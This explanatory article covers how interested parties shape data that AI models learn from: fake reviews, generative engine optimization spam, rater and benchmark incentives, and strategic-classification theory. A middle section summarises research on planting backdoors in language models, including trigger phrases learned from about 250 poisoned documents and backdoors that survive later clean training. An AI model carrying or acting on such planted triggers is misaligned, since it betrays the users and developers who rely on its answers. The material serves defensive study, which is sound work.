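# How interested parties shape the data that AI models learn from, and how to respond

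## Who shapes the data, and when it pays

AI models learn from data supplied by people and firms, many of whom care what the models learn. A seller wants good reviews to count, a job applicant wants to pass a screening model, and an AI developer wants a high score on a public test. Strategic shaping means changing, adding or withholding data to gain from what a model will learn or say, usually without wanting the model to fail. Data poisoning, where an attacker wants the model to fail or misbehave, is a separate problem. A contributor is anyone whose behaviour or text becomes data for a model. Computer scientists study contributors' incentives mostly under the name "strategic classification" and borrow much of their reasoning from the economics of fraud and crime.

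### One seller's reviews

In October 2014 the owner of Cure Encapsulations, a Brooklyn company that sold a weight-loss pill on Amazon, emailed a website that sold reviews. The owner wanted 30 reviews, three a day. The owner said the pill needed an average of 4.3 stars "in order to have the sales" and that competitors were trying to lower it to 4.2. The owner offered $1,000 on top of the price of the reviews if the site would spend twelve days answering any bad review with good ones from "real aged accounts". All of the company's $12.8 million in sales came through Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published the email after settling with the company in February 2019. *FTC Challenges Fake Paid-For Reviews on Amazon for The First Time*, a note by the law firm Olshan, cites the FTC's complaint for the date of the email.

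The owner was thinking about a star rating, but AI models now learn from reviews too. Amazon trained its shopping assistant, Rufus (renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026), on customer reviews among other data, and the assistant also draws on reviews when a shopper asks about a particular product. In *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) released 571.5 million Amazon reviews, written between June 1996 and September 2023, for training and testing recommendation models.

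It is unknown whether the reviews Cure Encapsulations bought ever reached a model. The settlement required the company to identify them to Amazon, which could then delete them. Deleting a review doesn't remove copies already made, and the previous edition of the research dataset ended in October 2018, four months before the settlement. Today, a single purchased review that goes undetected can affect a product's score, influence an AI answer and end up in a training set.

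### Four ways in

Data can shape a language model's behaviour as training data or as input when it answers (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*). *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) also covers the data used in fine-tuning and evaluation. Interested parties can therefore try to influence a model in four places: training data, retrieved pages, human feedback and benchmarks.

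Text takes the training route when it affects a model's answers by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Almost anyone who writes in public may have a stake in what models learn this way. Wührl and colleagues list incentives for writers that range from advertising income to building a personal brand or advancing a cause. Companies can publish more about themselves on sites that bulk collectors such as Common Crawl copy. Publishers can also withhold or license their text. Contributors have to wait for any benefit, because a developer must first collect the page, keep it through filtering, then train and release a model. Commercial developers do not disclose what they trained on, so contributors may never learn whether the effort worked.

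Many AI systems also look up pages when a user asks something, and this retrieval route is quicker. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that in late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products had been spamming the forum to get into chatbots' answers. Marketers call the broader practice of trying to appear in AI answers generative engine optimization (GEO). Cornell researchers found that AI research agents cite user-generated sites in roughly half of all queries, according to 404 Media, so a seller may need only a Reddit account to attempt this. The University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations* points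 out that sellers can also change the text of their own product pages to try to influence recommendations, although a system can retrieve a product and still not recommend it.

Human feedback enters later, when developers adjust a trained model using people's judgments of its answers. Some of these people work through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Appen, and others are users who press a thumbs-up button. Raters paid per rating earn more by reading less carefully, and those with a commercial or political interest can give higher ratings to answers that suit it. Each person controls only a few ratings, but fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than those used for initial training, so one rating can influence the model more than one web page.

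Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, are unusual because their questions need never enter the model. Their scores still influence what developers build next, which version they release and which model customers buy. Here the contributor is the developer, who can choose what to train for, which of several versions to submit and which results to publish. Developers have a large stake in the scores, and Wührl and colleagues' table lists investment, share prices and user growth among the AI industry's incentives. Hausenloy and colleagues count AI companies' internal teams among the evaluators, alongside outside auditors and government institutes, so the developer, which has the most to gain from a score, sometimes also produces it.

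### How a contributor decides

Researchers usually treat the contributor's choice as part of a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a rule first and the others respond. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the two players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant reads the rule and may alter the submitted data, at a cost. The contributor's best response is the action with the highest gain net of cost under that rule. In the paper's version, rejection is worth −1 and acceptance +1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected changes the data only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded, which may well differ from the rule that best fits the unaltered data.

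*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that the side that moves more slowly is in effect the leader, because the faster side has time to settle on its best response between any two of the slower side's moves. For example, a platform that retunes its ranking every night is following sellers who rewrite their pages twice a year. Contributors also seldom know the whole rule, as Podimata (2025) stresses in a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*. Assuming that people best-respond is useful for those who have studied a rule carefully, but less accurate for everyone else.

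Responding to a rule is not always bad. Gaming changes only the measured signal, while improvement also changes the quality the signal stands for. Hardt and colleagues base their example of gaming on the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If an admissions model counted books, parents could buy an attic full of them and leave them unread. This would break no rule, and neither would studying harder to get in, but a student who studied harder would arrive better prepared.

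Behaviour alone often does not show whether people are improving or gaming a model. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company whose hiring model counts contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicants have improved. If good engineers merely happen to contribute a lot, the applicants have gamed the model, even though their actions and effort are the same. Formally, a rule encourages improvement if people's average true skill is higher after they respond to it than it would otherwise have been. Miller and colleagues prove that designing such rules is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure. Treating every response as an attack is also a mistake. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018)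 points out that assessment also exists to motivate effort. For example, a seller can raise a rating by reading the complaints and fixing the product.

A rule is strategyproof when no contributor gains by misreporting. A rule that ignores everything contributors submit is strategyproof but useless, and it is harder to make a rule both strategyproof and accurate. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for getting close to the best achievable accuracy under some simple cost structures, and proved that the task is computationally intractable for costs in general.

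### The condition

Most working systems are not strategyproof, and the practical question is whether shaping pays. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economic analysis of law enforcement, assumes that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Applied to a contributor, with money standing in for benefit, shaping pays when

expected gain > cost + (chance of detection × penalty).

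Suppose a seller pays $500 for fake reviews and expects them to add $5,000 in profit, for a net gain of $4,500. If the platform catches the seller after the sales, it imposes a $20,000 fine, but the seller keeps the $5,000. The expected fine exceeds the net gain only if the chance of detection is above 22.5 percent. With a 10 percent chance, the seller still expects to make $2,500, while a 30 percent chance turns that into an expected loss of $1,500.

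The threshold depends heavily on whether a caught seller keeps the gain. Some economic models of crime assume that a caught offender keeps part of the proceeds, and others assume that the offender keeps nothing, according to FindLaw's review of them. If the platform catches the reviews early enough to wipe out the $5,000 as well, the threshold falls to 18 percent. If it wipes out the gain but charges no fine, the seller risks only the $500 already spent, and detection has to exceed 90 percent. Removal alone is therefore a weak deterrent, even at large scale. Reddit was removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day by July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), but a buyer who loses only the votes can buy more.

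The $5,000 is also an average over successes and failures. It could represent a one-in-ten chance of $50,000, and for AI search the chance of success can be low. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools picked it up within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed.

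The risk of getting caught grows with each fake review. If each of thirty fake reviews independently has a 1 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 26 percent, which is enough to deter the seller above. The deterrent works only if the platform can trace a single exposed review back to the person who paid for all thirty.

### Four levers

The operator of a dataset or platform can influence each term in the condition. The table applies one change at a time to the seller's case, assuming the seller keeps the gain.

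| Change | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Halve the reviews' influence, so the gain is $2,500 | 10% |
| Raise the cost of faking to $2,000 | 15% |
| Double the penalty to $40,000 | 11.25% |
| Pay $1,500 for truthful data, which a faker forgoes | 15% |

Unlike the other options, reducing each contributor's influence can work even if nobody is checking, because shaping the data stops paying once the gain drops below the $500 cost. But honest contributors lose influence as well. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a lender who stops counting self-reported assets because applicants can inflate them. The lender loses a useful signal, and truthful applicants with real savings lose the credit they deserved.

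Raising the cost of faking means asking for things that honest contributors already have and fakers must buy. A possible example is in the Cure Encapsulations email, where the owner specified aged accounts, presumably because new ones looked suspicious. Old accounts are harder to get. Like reducing influence, and unlike penalties, this approach works even against gaming that breaks no rule, such as the attic of books.

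A contributor who judges a gamble by its average result responds only to the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. In the seller's case, a 45 percent chance of a $10,000 fine deters exactly as well as a 4.5 percent chance of a $100,000 one. In practice, the chance and the size of a penalty have different effects. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the chance of conviction affects offending more than changing the punishment does. Checks also lead to some honest people being accused. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild penalties. They also find that, once false accusations count, the best level of checking is just enough to deter gaming. Contributors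 differ in what they stand to lose, so even a well-chosen audit rate will leave some of them gaming.

Penalties are limited by what the offender can pay. The judgment against Cure Encapsulations was for $12.8 million, but because of the defendants' finances, the FTC agreed to suspend it if they paid $50,000 and some overdue taxes. The $50,000 is about 0.4 percent of the company's sales. If the fake reviews had brought in profit equal to even half a percent of sales, or $64,000, a $50,000 payment would not have deterred the company even if it had been certain of being caught, leaving aside the settlement's other terms.

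Rewarding truthful data makes honesty worth more. If faking reviews rules out the $1,500 reward, the threshold falls to 15 percent, but if the seller can fake them and still collect the reward unless caught, it falls only to about 21 percent. Making the honest route cheaper has the same effect as a payment. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's lending example, an applicant just short of approval can fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2 or earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. With a 5 percent chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40 percent chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The switch comes at 20 percent. If the lender could lower the credential's cost to 0.4, perhaps by subsidising the course, the switch would come at 10 percent.

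## Telling interested shaping from poisoning

The four levers only affect contributors who weigh what they gain against what they lose. Someone who wants a model to fail may accept losses that would deter any seller. An operator who finds suspicious data therefore has to work out what kind of contributor supplied it before choosing a response.

### Six questions

Suppose the operator of a review site notices forty glowing reviews of one diet pill, all posted within a week. Six questions help tell shaping from poisoning.

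| Question | Points to shaping | Points to poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What does the contributor want? | A working model that favours them | A model that fails or misbehaves |
| What does it cost them? | Less than they could plausibly earn | More than any plausible profit |
| Is each item false taken alone? | Often not, only selective or exaggerated | Often, but some attacks use correct items |
| How many contributors do it? | Many, each a little | A few, each a lot |
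| Would they stop if the reward vanished? | Yes | No |
| Is it lawful? | Anything from legal to fraudulent | More likely unlawful |

Interested shaping differs from poisoning mainly in its aim, and the direction of the errors is a clue to that aim. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) points out that sellers try to make their products look better, not worse. Forty reviews that all favour one pill are consistent with a seller promoting it. If the same accounts also gave random scores to toasters and garden hoses, someone might be trying to ruin the ratings altogether, although a fake reviewer might do the same to make the accounts look real. The cost of the campaign can help to decide between the two. A seller might well spend $500 to earn $5,000, but if the campaign cost more than the pill could ever bring in, the operator should look for another motive.

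Falsehood is a weak test for poisoning, because fact-checking items one at a time will miss many attacks that use true statements or leave labels unchanged. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an attack that selects truthful evidence from a pool and arranges it into a narrative. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, distinguishes attacks that change the labels on examples from "clean-label" attacks, which alter the examples but keep their labels.

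The operator should count the people contributing, not their accounts. Cure Encapsulations wanted to buy thirty reviews that would have looked like they came from thirty different customers, although a single company was buying them all.

The operator can sometimes test whether the reward matters. For example, the site could announce that supplement reviews won't affect search rankings for one month. If suspicious supplement reviews fall from 400 a week to 50 while other categories stay level, most of the people behind them were trying to influence the rankings. The announcement is essential because contributors can't respond to a change they don't know about.

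The law mainly determines which penalties are available. Buying reviews, as Cure Encapsulations did, is shaping, and so is filling an attic with unread books, as the parents do. The FTC acted against the company, but the parents break no rule.

### The same damage from ten people or a thousand

Researchers who model poisoning usually give the attacker a small share of the data and few limits on what to put there. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the data a model learns from as

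(1 − ε) × clean data + ε × poison

where ε is the poisoned share. A cautious defender assumes that the poison will be whatever does the most harm. In models of strategic behaviour, by contrast, everyone may alter their data but has to pay to do it. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, write the best response of a person with features x to a rule h as

the x′ that maximises γ · h(x′) − cost(x, x′)

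where h(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and γ is what acceptance is worth to that person.

A simple average shows why the difference matters. Suppose 1,000 people each report a number, the true mean is 0, and honest reports are rarely more than 3 away from it. Ten of them are attackers who each submit 10 instead of their honest number. This adds about 100 to the total, so the mean rises to about 0.1. The operator can drop every report more than 5 away from the median, which removes the ten false reports and brings the mean back to about 0.

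Suppose instead that all 1,000 people add 0.1 to their honest reports. The mean again rises to 0.1, but no report stands out. The median has also risen by 0.1, so the operator drops nothing. Trimming a fixed percentage from the top and bottom fails too, because everyone has kept their place in the order. A cleverer filter would do no better, because the inflated reports look exactly like honest reports from a population whose true mean is 0.1. The operator needs information from outside the data. Comparing a handful of reports with the true values would reveal the problem, since each report would be 0.1 too high.

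Changing the incentives works better here. Suppose inflating a report by s earns a person 0.1 × s but takes effort and risk equivalent to s²/2. The reward minus the effort and risk is highest at s = 0.1, so everyone adds 0.1. If the operator halves the reward or doubles the effort and risk, everyone adds 0.05, and the error in the mean halves. Neither change would stop ten people who want the mean to be wrong and will submit 10 regardless of the effort and risk.

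Trimming has limits even against attackers. Those who know the cut-off can submit reports just under 5, and about twenty of these would raise the mean by 0.1 again. A lower cut-off would make that harder but discard more honest reports. Halder and colleagues analyse this trade-off for data in which rare, extreme examples carry real information, which makes strict trimming especially harmful.

Treating every contributor as a saboteur can make a model less accurate, as experiments by Ehrenberg and colleagues illustrate. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested models against opponents who slightly altered the pictures shown to the finished model, not its training data, to change the labels it gave. A normally trained model labelled 93.1 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, while a model trained to withstand every kind of attack labelled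 only 79.8 percent correctly.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also trained a model specifically against opponents who gain only when an animal is classified as a vehicle or a vehicle as an animal. It scored 85.1 percent on unaltered pictures and 73.4 percent against those opponents, compared with 67.4 percent for the all-purpose defence. But when the assumption about motive was wrong and the opponent welcomed any error, the specialised model scored 33.4 percent and the all-purpose one 45.5 percent. An operator should therefore have some evidence about what contributors want before relaxing the defences against sabotage.

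### How few documents a backdoor needs

The share of poisoned data is sometimes the wrong measure of an attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

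The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text. Into each training set they scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a rare phrase to random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and to write normally otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, yet they worked about equally well. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack.

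Gibberish output is easy to plant, and Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues have since tested this on models of up to 4 billion parameters, which they trained to carry out computer tasks. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the initial training text, a harmful planted behaviour survived the later clean training and was stronger in larger models. With 2,500 documents, ten times the 2025 figure, only a faint effect remained. So 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor, but the 0.1 percent result shows that developers can't count on later training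 to remove one.

Getting documents into a training set is a separate obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen web page has about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, 250 successes would take around 190,000 attempts. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. In strategic shaping the order is usually reversed, because contributors respond to a rule the operator has already committed to.

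### Why the number does not apply to popular beliefs

The 2025 result depends on the trigger being rare, so it doesn't show that a seller could use 250 web pages to change what a model says about any topic. If no clean document contains the trigger phrase, the model learns what follows it only from the 250 planted documents, however much other text the developer adds. But if a million documents already discuss a well-known phone's battery, 250 more would be only 0.025 percent of the total. To reach a tenth, the seller would need about 111,000 documents, and that number grows as the training set grows.

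Adding clean data can strengthen a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written while instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for them mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests did not mention Michael, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

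Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation based on regression. In the original lists the name and the task always appear together, so training can't separate their effects, and the model mostly links German to the task. In the ordinary lists the task appears without the name or German, so adding them shifts the link to the name. Clean text about a phone's battery instead weakens the association the seller wants, because it bears directly on the claim the seller is trying to change.

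Models responded more gradually to added documents in experiments on factual claims than in the trigger experiments. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that asserted 40 false facts. Its rate of belief in them was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and only 32 percent with 500. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding relevant documents consistently helps a model learn a fact but does not guarantee that the model will learn it.

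Graf and colleagues ran the closest test of commercial shaping. They trained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. Without the planted text, their largest model preferred the chosen company in 52.5 percent of test comparisons. When planted text made up 0.001 percent of the training data, the figure rose to 63.7 percent. That is roughly half a million tokens (word fragments), about as much text as the 250 documents in the 2025 study. A hundred times as much planted text raised the figure only to 71.5 percent. After the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, the advantage shrank to between 2 and 3.5 points for every amount of planted text.

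These results don't show that popular beliefs are safe. A small amount of text moved the raw model, though on a question where it started close to even. It is also uncertain whether familiarity protects a belief when a model encounters contrary evidence while answering. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a finding that models resist mixed evidence more when a fact is popular, but its own experiments found that models gave up well-practised rules more readily.

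The useful comparison for an operator is between the planted text and the rest of the data on the same subject. An obscure product resembles a rare trigger because little other text mentions either. If only 50 other pages mention a new supplement, 250 planted ones would make up 83 percent of the total.

### Gaming as a one-sided attack

The motives differ, but learning theorists can describe gaming and attacks on a finished model with the same mathematics. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) gives each person a number r for how much that person wants a positive decision. If r is 0 for everyone, nobody games. If r is 1 for everyone, this is the usual model of strategic classification. If r is 1 for people who deserve a negative decision and −1 for people who deserve a positive one, everyone wants the model to be wrong, as an adversary would.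 Real preferences can be more mixed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people with paid leave tended to want tests, while some lower-paid workers without leave avoided them for fear of losing income.

Lechner and Urner describe gaming as a "one-sided" adversarial perturbation. Let U(x, y) be the set of features that someone with true features x and correct label y might present. An adversary may pick any features in reach, whatever the correct label. In the gaming version, only unqualified applicants (y = 0) disguise themselves, in order to appear qualified, so U(x, 0) contains every x′ that costs at most γ to reach, while U(x, 1) contains only x.

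Lechner and Urner also count the burden on honest people. In one example, applicants score 1, 2, 3 or 4, those with 3 or 4 are qualified, and anyone can raise a score by one point. If the pass mark is between 2 and 3, unqualified applicants at 2 pass by inflating their scores. If it is between 3 and 4, every decision is correct, but qualified applicants at 3 have to inflate their scores to pass. A designer who considered only accuracy would always choose the higher mark. Lechner and Urner's measure counts both outcomes as errors, so the choice depends on whether there are more applicants at 2 or at 3.

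Because the mathematics is shared, results about adversaries also apply to gaming. Lechner and Urner adapt one such result to show that any family of rules with limited complexity (finite VC dimension) remains learnable under their measure. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for plain accuracy, provided each person can choose among at most k alternative sets of features. If each person's possible changes are known during training, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of k, so going from 10 alternatives to 1,000 roughly triples it.

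The unified view leaves out much of what this kind of operator needs to know. Sundaram and colleagues assume that the training data are clean and that people alter only what they show the finished model, so purchased reviews in a training set fall outside their analysis. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) comes closer to that case. It models a party that chooses the whole dataset it reports, in order to steer the learner towards a model that serves the party's interests.

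The one-sided view also assumes that changing a person's features never changes the correct label, which excludes the student who improves by studying harder. This assumption matters for theory as well as ethics. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) proves that a family of rules can be learnable when people game them but unlearnable when people can really improve. In other cases, improvement makes learning easier.

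For someone running a platform, the theory's most serious omission is that it takes the set of attacks U as given, even though an operator can shrink U by making acceptance less valuable or faking harder.

### Borderline cases

Some campaigns combine a poisoner's methods with a seller's motives. In Graf and colleagues' scenario, a company would spread automated comments across the web, as an attacker might. This is still shaping, because the company would want a working assistant that recommends its brand. But since all the comments come from one sponsor, the operator should look for coordinated accounts and repeated text as well as reduce the reward for shaping.

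A seller who posts false one-star reviews of a competitor wants to harm the competitor, not the model. The seller would stop if ratings no longer affected sales, so this is also shaping, and probably fraud.

Payment schemes create another form of interested shaping. When several organisations train a model together, some may receive credit according to how much their data helped. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) studies participants who manipulate the measure of their contribution while keeping the shared model accurate, so tests of its accuracy would not detect the manipulation. The organisers need to fix the payment rule.

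Users who coordinate their data can also look like attackers. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes that their methods are technically close to poisoning but their goals are often constructive, so the operator has to ask what those users want the model to do.

The operator should classify a hired saboteur's work as poisoning, because the client is paying for the model to fail. The saboteur would stop if the money stopped, which looks like shaping, so the operator should apply the questions to the client rather than the saboteur.

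The hardest case is a seller who plants a hidden trigger so that a shopping assistant recommends the seller's pill whenever a particular phrase appears. The motive is profit, but making the assistant misbehave in a chosen way is poisoning, so the operator should treat it as such and search the data and the model for the trigger. Unlike most saboteurs, this attacker has a business to lose, so a large enough fine could still deter them.

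## Setting a decision rule that people will adapt to

Most contributors respond to the operator's rule rather than planting hidden triggers. An operator who can predict their response can pick a rule that still works afterwards. Researchers have mostly studied this for decisions about people, such as loans and university admissions, but the reasoning also applies to a review site deciding which reviews to count.

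### The model

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was among the first papers to treat the problem as a game. In early versions of the game, one side's gain was the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues object that this doesn't fit admissions, where a good student and a good college both gain from an acceptance. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the designer commits to a model first, and training takes the other side's best response into account. The paper concentrates on linear models and on penalties that grow with the square of the change to the data.

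In the Jury and Contestant game, Jury's payoff is the share of people who, after any gaming, receive the label they deserved before it. Both players know how much each change deducts from Contestant's payoff.

Hardt and colleagues' solution works for costs they call separable, where every profile has a price and moving to a more expensive one costs the difference. For example, a household with 50 books pays for another 50 to look like a household with 100. Once a school accepts some profile, everyone who can afford that profile gets in, so the school may as well accept every profile with the same price or a higher one. The best rule is therefore a single cut-off on price. To find it, Jury takes a sample of labelled examples and works out who would pay to reach each possible cut-off. It then keeps the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes. If there are several separate ways to fake, Jury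 needs a cut-off for each and has to try all the combinations, of which there are about a billion with 1,000 examples and three ways to fake.

Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They roughly estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link is expensive because the link is often the point of the message, while adding words costs very little. They then calculated how spammers would respond to each filter, using different costs from those their own filter assumed. Their filter beat a standard one (a linear support vector machine) even when the simulated spammers changed their reviews only slightly. This is good evidence that the method works even when its assumed costs are wrong. But no real spammers were responding, so the experiment didn't test whether they behave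 as the model assumes.

### How far to raise the bar

The one-dimensional case shows most of what is going on. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and each faked point costs k. An applicant who is d points short pays k × d, which is worth paying as long as

k × d ≤ 1, or d ≤ 1/k

Assume that someone who would just break even by raising their score does so. People will then raise their scores by up to 1/k points. To accept exactly those whose true score is at least T, the operator should publish a bar of T + 1/k.

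Take a lender who wants to accept true scores of 600 or more, with k = 0.02. Applicants will fake up to 1/0.02 = 50 points, so the bar should be 650. (In Hardt and colleagues' version the gap between rejection and acceptance is worth 2, and the same k would move people by up to 100 points.)

| True score | Qualified? | Bar at 600 | Bar at 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
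| 560 | No | Pays 0.80, accepted | Rejected |
| 590 | No | Pays 0.20, accepted | Rejected |
| 610 | Yes | Accepted free | Pays 0.80, accepted |
| 640 | Yes | Accepted free | Pays 0.20, accepted |
| 660 | Yes | Accepted free | Accepted free |

With the cutoff at 650, the lender makes no mistakes, but qualified people between 600 and 650 have to fake their scores to get loans they already deserved. Someone at 600 spends the entire value of the loan on getting it. If scores are spread evenly across that range, people in it spend about half the loan's value on average.

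### Who pays for the accuracy

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They prove that whenever a more conservative rule makes the institution more accurate, it also increases the burden, and that disadvantaged groups can bear more of it.

The burden is harder to share fairly when faking costs one group more than another. Suppose each faked point costs members of group A 0.02 and members of group B 0.04, perhaps because B can't afford coaching. Members of A can then raise their scores by 50 points and members of B by only 25. A bar of 650 is right for A but rejects qualified members of B with true scores from 600 to 624. A bar of 625 is right for B but accepts unqualified members of A with true scores from 575 to 599. If scores are equally spread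 in both groups and B is larger, a lender who wants to make the fewest mistakes will choose 625.

Suppose a charity halves B's costs to help them compete. Both groups can now move 50 points, so the lender raises the bar to 650. A member of B with a true score of 610 used to pay 15 × 0.04 = 0.60 and now pays 40 × 0.02 = 0.80. A member of A with the same score used to pay 0.30 and now also pays 0.80. No applicant is better off, and only the lender gains. Subsidising faking is therefore a bad way to help people, at least when the bar moves in response.

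Auditing can let the lender lower the bar again. In the first example, suppose the lender catches 40 percent of fakers, and being caught leaves them 2.5 worse off than being accepted. The expected loss is 1, which equals the value of acceptance, so nobody fakes and a bar of 600 works. Qualified applicants lose nothing, as long as the audit doesn't wrongly accuse them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the firm set a separate audit rate for each feature, so a lender could check self-reported assets often and ignore a credential that nobody can forge. The lender can then keep a feature in the rule that predicts well but is easy to fake.

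### Training for the response

Real rules use many features, and raising one bar isn't enough. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, build the expected response into the training itself. Suppose a rule gives weight w to some behaviour, and changing the behaviour by d costs ½ × c × d². People gain most by changing it by w/c. Training then looks for the constant a and weight w that minimise the average of

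(y − a − w × (x + w/c))²

where y is the right decision for a person and x is that person's natural behaviour. Ordinary training leaves out the w/c.

If c is the same for everyone, everyone shifts by the same amount and only the constant has to change, as when the bar moved from 600 to 650. The problem is harder when c varies, because a high value of the behaviour may then mean that a person is a good candidate or just good at faking. The method usually responds by giving the behaviour less weight. Occasionally it should give it more, as when the applicants a firm wants are also the ones who find a signal easiest to produce, because the faking is then informative.

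Björkegren and colleagues tested this in Nairobi with 1,557 people, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated the lending apps common in Kenya, which turn phone use into a credit score. In the early weeks, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to find out how hard each one was to change. They found that outgoing calls were about fourteen times as hard to change as outgoing texts. In later weeks, they offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners.

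The standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters. When the researchers showed participants the rule, the typical error in the payments was $3.48 with the robust rule and $3.68 with the standard one, a difference of about 5 percent. When they kept the rule secret, the errors were almost equal, at $3.53 and $3.55.

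These are modest gains on a hard prediction task. The average payout was only about $3.30, and before anyone had a reason to game the rules, phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income. The data for each disclosed income rule covered fewer than a hundred person-weeks. The results across all the outcomes are stronger. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 points) and of robust rules by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points).

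Researchers have documented gaming in New York school exams, Chinese pollution monitoring and Chilean fish markets, so there is little doubt that people respond to rules. The field evidence on whether an operator gains much by anticipating the response comes mainly from one experiment with small stakes, by Björkegren and colleagues. They knew of no earlier work that had estimated a rule designed to anticipate gaming, deployed it and tested it on people who were really trying to beat it.

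Measuring costs with an experiment is expensive, and a survey might work instead. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares the two in simulations of the disclosed rules. For income, costs estimated from hypothetical questions reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for measured costs. The survey didn't help for intelligence. An operator that can't afford an experiment could reasonably start with a survey, then check the answers for the few features that carry the most weight.

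### Publishing the rule, or part of it

Operators often keep rules secret to make them harder to game. Secrecy did protect the standard rule in Nairobi, where participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But secrecy can fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who worked out a lender's rule over several months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

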